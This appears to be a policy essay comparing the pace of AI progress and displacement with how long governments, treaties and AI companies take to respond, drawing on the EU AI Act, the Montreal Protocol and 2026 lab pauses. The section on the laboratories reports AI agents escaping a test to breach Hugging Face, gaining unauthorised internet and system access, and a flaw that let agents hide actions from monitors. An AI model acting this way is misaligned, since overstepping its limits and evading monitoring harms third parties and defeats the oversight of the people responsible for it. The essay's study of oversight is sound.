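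Staff impressions suggest a much larger effect. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If research had become 8 or 12 times faster, Anthropic's models should have improved far more than twice as fast, unless something else was limiting their progress.

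OpenAI's data suggest a smaller effect. Mother Jones reports that, on a measure similar to METR's, the company found only a slight increase in how fast its models improve. Its agents succeeded in 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs but only 35 percent of attempts to launch them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents struggle to plan experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain errors that take people a long time to correct. Researchers clearly still find the agents valuable, since the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October.

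Naam uses company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He calculates that AI reaches 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times longer. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so AI would close it in 20 months if the length of real tasks it can handle doubled every four months, in line with the trend. Naam finds that this length grew much more slowly between June and October. But researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

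The evidence supports a modest feedback loop better than a runaway one. AI is helping to build AI, and at Anthropic it may have nearly doubled the pace of development. No published data show that each round of improvement makes the next one faster, and none show a similar effect on how quickly hospitals, courts or factories adopt the results.

### Comparing the rates of loss

A halving time makes it possible to compare AI with the hominin case in the same unit. Suppose people hold a share *s₀* of something at the start and *s₁* after a time *t*. If the share keeps falling at the same proportional rate, it will halve every

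*t × ln 2 / ln(s₀ / s₁)*

In the earlier example, 10,000 Neanderthals dwindled to 10 in 2,500 years, which means that the population halved about every 250 years.

| What people hold | Change | Halving time | Compared with the Neanderthal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours that agents cannot complete alone | 77% to 54% in 7 months | 14 months | Over 200 times faster |
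| Anthropic research that Claude does not lead | 99% to 74% in 6 months | 14 months | Over 200 times faster |
| US firms that do not use AI | 82% to 78% in 8 months | 9 years | 27 times faster |
| Young workers' employment in exposed jobs, relative to peers | 100% to 81% in nearly 4 years | 12 years | About 20 times faster |
| US working hours without generative AI | 100% to between 96.5% and 99.5% in 21 months | 34 to 240 years | 1 to 7 times faster |

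The time horizon doubles about every four months, which is roughly 750 times as fast as the Neanderthal population changed. Almost all of that difference is gone in the last row, where the low estimate has generative AI spreading into American working hours during its first 21 months only slightly faster than Neanderthals disappeared.

The figures in these rows overstate how much people have lost so far, because a person who spends an hour working with a chatbot is still working, and a firm that adopts AI may employ as many people as before. They could also understate what comes next, because technologies usually spread slowly before they spread fast. The estimate of working hours is more than two years old and covers only the beginning of AI's spread. Similarly, no halving time could be calculated for American horses and mules while their numbers were growing, but once the numbers began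 to fall, they halved about every 13 years.

AI capability changes within months, and so does the division of labour inside AI companies. Change across the wider economy takes years and may take decades. Even Brooks's fifty years would be less than two human generations, and someone who was a child when ChatGPT appeared could live through all of it. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* overlapped across Europe for about a hundred generations or more.

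## How long institutions take to respond

People who notice AI displacing them within their own lifetimes still have to decide how to respond and then act. Dates from real cases show how long each stage takes. Here, noticing ends when those who could respond know there is a problem, deciding ends when they settle on a response, and acting ends when the response takes effect.

### The European Union's AI Act

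The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use and had no rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add such rules during negotiations. They agreed on a text in December 2023 and adopted it in May 2024. Companies that made general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026.

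Deciding took 37 months and acting another 27, for a total of 64. At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon of the best models would double about nine times in that period, a 500-fold increase. The response took 45 months if counted from the release of ChatGPT.

The Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, school admissions and deciding who gets a loan, will take longer still. These duties include making sure a person can oversee and overrule the system. They were due to start in August 2026, with an extra year for AI built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The delay became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).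 The duties will now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products. Those dates are 80 and 88 months after the Commission first proposed the Act.

These duties bear most directly on unnoticed displacement. Until they apply, a bank could let software reject loan applications and stop having anyone check the decisions without breaking the AI Act, though it might break older data-protection law.

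The EU would probably need less than 64 months next time. The Commission can now demand documents from a company, test its models and order it to restrict or withdraw them, so it could respond to a new danger without a new law. It has had these powers only since August, and there is little evidence of how quickly it would use them.

California, a single American state, has moved faster. Its law on the most capable models took effect in January 2026, twelve months after Senator Scott Wiener introduced it. But the governor had vetoed a stricter bill of Wiener's in 2024, and the process took 23 months if counted from that bill's introduction. The new law mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

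### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is often cited as a model of how countries can deal with a global threat. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 two dozen countries signed the protocol.

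The treaty came 13 years after the warning but only 28 months after the report of the hole. This supports the view that a visible event speeds up decisions. But the hole does not fully explain the treaty, since countries had already signed a framework agreement on ozone two months before the report.

The Montreal Protocol took effect in January 1989 and at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Its members tightened it in 1990 and again in 1992, and rich countries had to stop producing CFCs almost entirely by 1996. They could move quickly because the protocol lets its members speed up cuts to gases it already covers without each country having to ratify the change.

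Circumstances were also unusually favourable. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes instead. The damage was slow and mostly reversible, and a 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone layer over Antarctica would recover by about 2066. A few companies also make the most capable AI models, but they have no equally profitable substitute to sell, and a loss of control over AI might not reverse itself.

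### The laboratories in 2026

AI companies responded to their own accidents much faster than governments usually respond. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but the managers who handled a related fault in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing.

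The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the attack began and nearly eight weeks after the first signs. Its staff linked the alarm to the attack the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several of the early signs and failed to act on them.

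OpenAI acted within days. It immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning for the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced these measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That run restarted on 28 August, 40 days after the alarm, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

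On 7 August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because the model might be dangerously good at hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. By 1 September, OpenAI considered its safeguards good enough to release Astra.

OpenAI used the time to make real changes. Its new monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding suspicious activity. If they cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. The system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. In a test that OpenAI designed and ran itself, based on the July incident, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of runs, while OpenAI reports that Astra never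 did.

About three weeks after the large run restarted, another research model gained limited internet access without permission. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed eleven days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause must therefore have started on about 20 September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives the same date for the incident, so OpenAI seems to have reacted within a day.

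The repairs may not be complete. Later in October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported further weaknesses they had found earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its public products, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

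Anthropic took longer to notice its own problem. Its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in three incidents, the first in April, and nobody noticed for about three months. Anthropic began to check its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. A congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar says that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour.

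Once it knew, Anthropic also acted within weeks. It paused outside tests of its models' hacking skills, and it paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In April, the company had also frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month because staff were creating tasks faster than they could check them. They found faults in more than 10 percent of the tasks.

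On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company wanted stronger safeguards first and that no incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller experiments continued. UA.News' Chinese edition adds that Semafor editor Reed Albergotti thinks a slower pace also suits the laboratories financially, because each new model costs more than the last.

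The companies therefore responded quickly, but mainly to faults in their own security. They resumed training once they thought they had fixed enough of these faults, and no pause was long enough for a legislature to pass a law.

### From a letter to a law

A week after OpenAI's admission, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, which eventually had 1,386 signatures. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among those who signed. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. The letter calls for society to have the option of slowing down, but does not say that society should slow down now.

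The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. He wrote that it noticeably increased his hope that humanity would survive. The letter was not a revolt against management, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording.

On 3 September, the lawmakers who sponsored three state laws on AI safety called the recent incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest laboratories all endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

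On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The signing came 80 days after the attack on Hugging Face began, which is fast for an agreement between rival companies and a government. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

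By early December the leading companies were still only proposing stricter rules. Amodei asked Congress for a law, arguing that nothing else would make every company comply. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested limiting how far AI could surpass human intelligence, and raising the limit as safety methods improved. OpenAI proposed measuring this with "perplexity", which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki conceded that laboratories calculate it differently, so regulators could not yet use it to hold every company to the same limit.

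### When everyone notices and nobody slows down

The students stayed in the smoky room partly because everyone else looked calm. AI companies can openly agree that they are alarmed and still keep going, because whichever stops first may lose to the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company gains by continuing, whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would be better off slowing down together.

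This pressure has weakened Anthropic's promises. The company once committed to pausing if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment for cases where it had no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Fortune reported in September that both OpenAI and Anthropic were said to be working on more powerful models during the summer's pauses.

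Yet OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals. Four days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards it had set out, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So the dilemma is less strict than it sounds, at least for short pauses.

A rough calculation shows why the length of the pause matters. Suppose two companies are level and the time horizon of their models doubles every four months. If one stops completely for two weeks, the other's time horizon will be about 8 percent longer. After six weeks it will be 27 percent longer, and after a year it will be eight times as long. A company might accept a two-week delay to avoid another embarrassing accident, but it would be unlikely to accept a year's delay. The "extra year or two" that Amodei has called for would therefore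 need an agreement, or a law that binds everyone.

Companies may not be free to make such an agreement on their own. Rivals that agreed to slow down could be accused of running a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a deal would be legal, UA.News reports. Some businesses also lose money when AI development slows. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, rejects the idea that the industry needs to slow down.

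A law in one country would not remove the pressure that comes from companies in another. The employees' letter says that countries, like companies, face strong pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, added that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse. The most effective response may therefore need a treaty. Countries took 13 years from the first warning to sign the ozone treaty, even though the main producers could sell substitutes.

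### Two years or twenty

The response condition can now be tried with real dates. Suppose first that the loss becomes irreversible after two years. Counted from the first signs in late May, OpenAI's response to the July incident would fit easily, but the AI Act would not, even if nobody had needed any time to notice the problem:

*OpenAI: 54 days to notice + 40 days to decide and act = 94 days < 2 years*

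*AI Act: 37 months to decide + 27 months to act = 64 months > 2 years*

People may notice a loss only after part of it has happened. If they notice a quarter of the way through, as in the earlier model, they have 18 months left when the loss takes two years and 15 years left when it takes twenty.

| Response | Time it took | Does it fit in 18 months? | Does it fit in 15 years? |
|---|---|---|---|
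| OpenAI's repairs and restart | About 3 months, including noticing | Yes | Yes |
| White House accord | 80 days to signature | Yes, if companies keep their promises | Yes, on the same condition |
| California's law | 12 months, or 23 with the vetoed bill | Only without the veto | Yes |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 64 months | No | Yes |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | 80 to 88 months | No | Yes |
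| Montreal Protocol in force | 14.5 years | No | Barely |
| End of most CFC production in rich countries | 21.5 years | No | No |

These times don't measure whether each response would be strong enough. The responses that fit into 18 months are also the weakest. Companies can fix their own security, sign a pledge or publish their safety plans, but none of this would stop a bank or a government from handing its decisions to software.

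Pauses could in principle give people time to adopt stronger measures. If 18 months were left, people would have to delay the loss by 46 months to have the 64 months the AI Act took. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, less than 2 percent of that delay, and applied to only one company.

If the loss took two years, people would depend mostly on powers that already existed when they noticed it, such as the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models. They could also use a treaty that its members can tighten quickly, like the Montreal Protocol, but it would have to be in place beforehand. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) suggests it may be desirable for governments to be able to change constitutions quickly and to impose global rules much faster than countries can negotiate and ratify treaties.

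Bostrom and colleagues warn that governments may rush through bad regulation, and that rapid change could weaken principles such as consent and accountability. An agency that could halt an AI company's work within a week might stop a disaster, but it could also use that power to favour the company's rivals or serve whoever controlled the government.

If the loss took twenty years, governments would have time to negotiate a treaty and correct bad laws. But legislators might feel less urgency, and the technology would keep changing while they worked. The Commission's original proposal was out of date within 19 months. The Montreal Protocol was signed 13 years after the first warning, and an AI treaty that took as long would have to cover systems that nobody had imagined at the first warning about AI.
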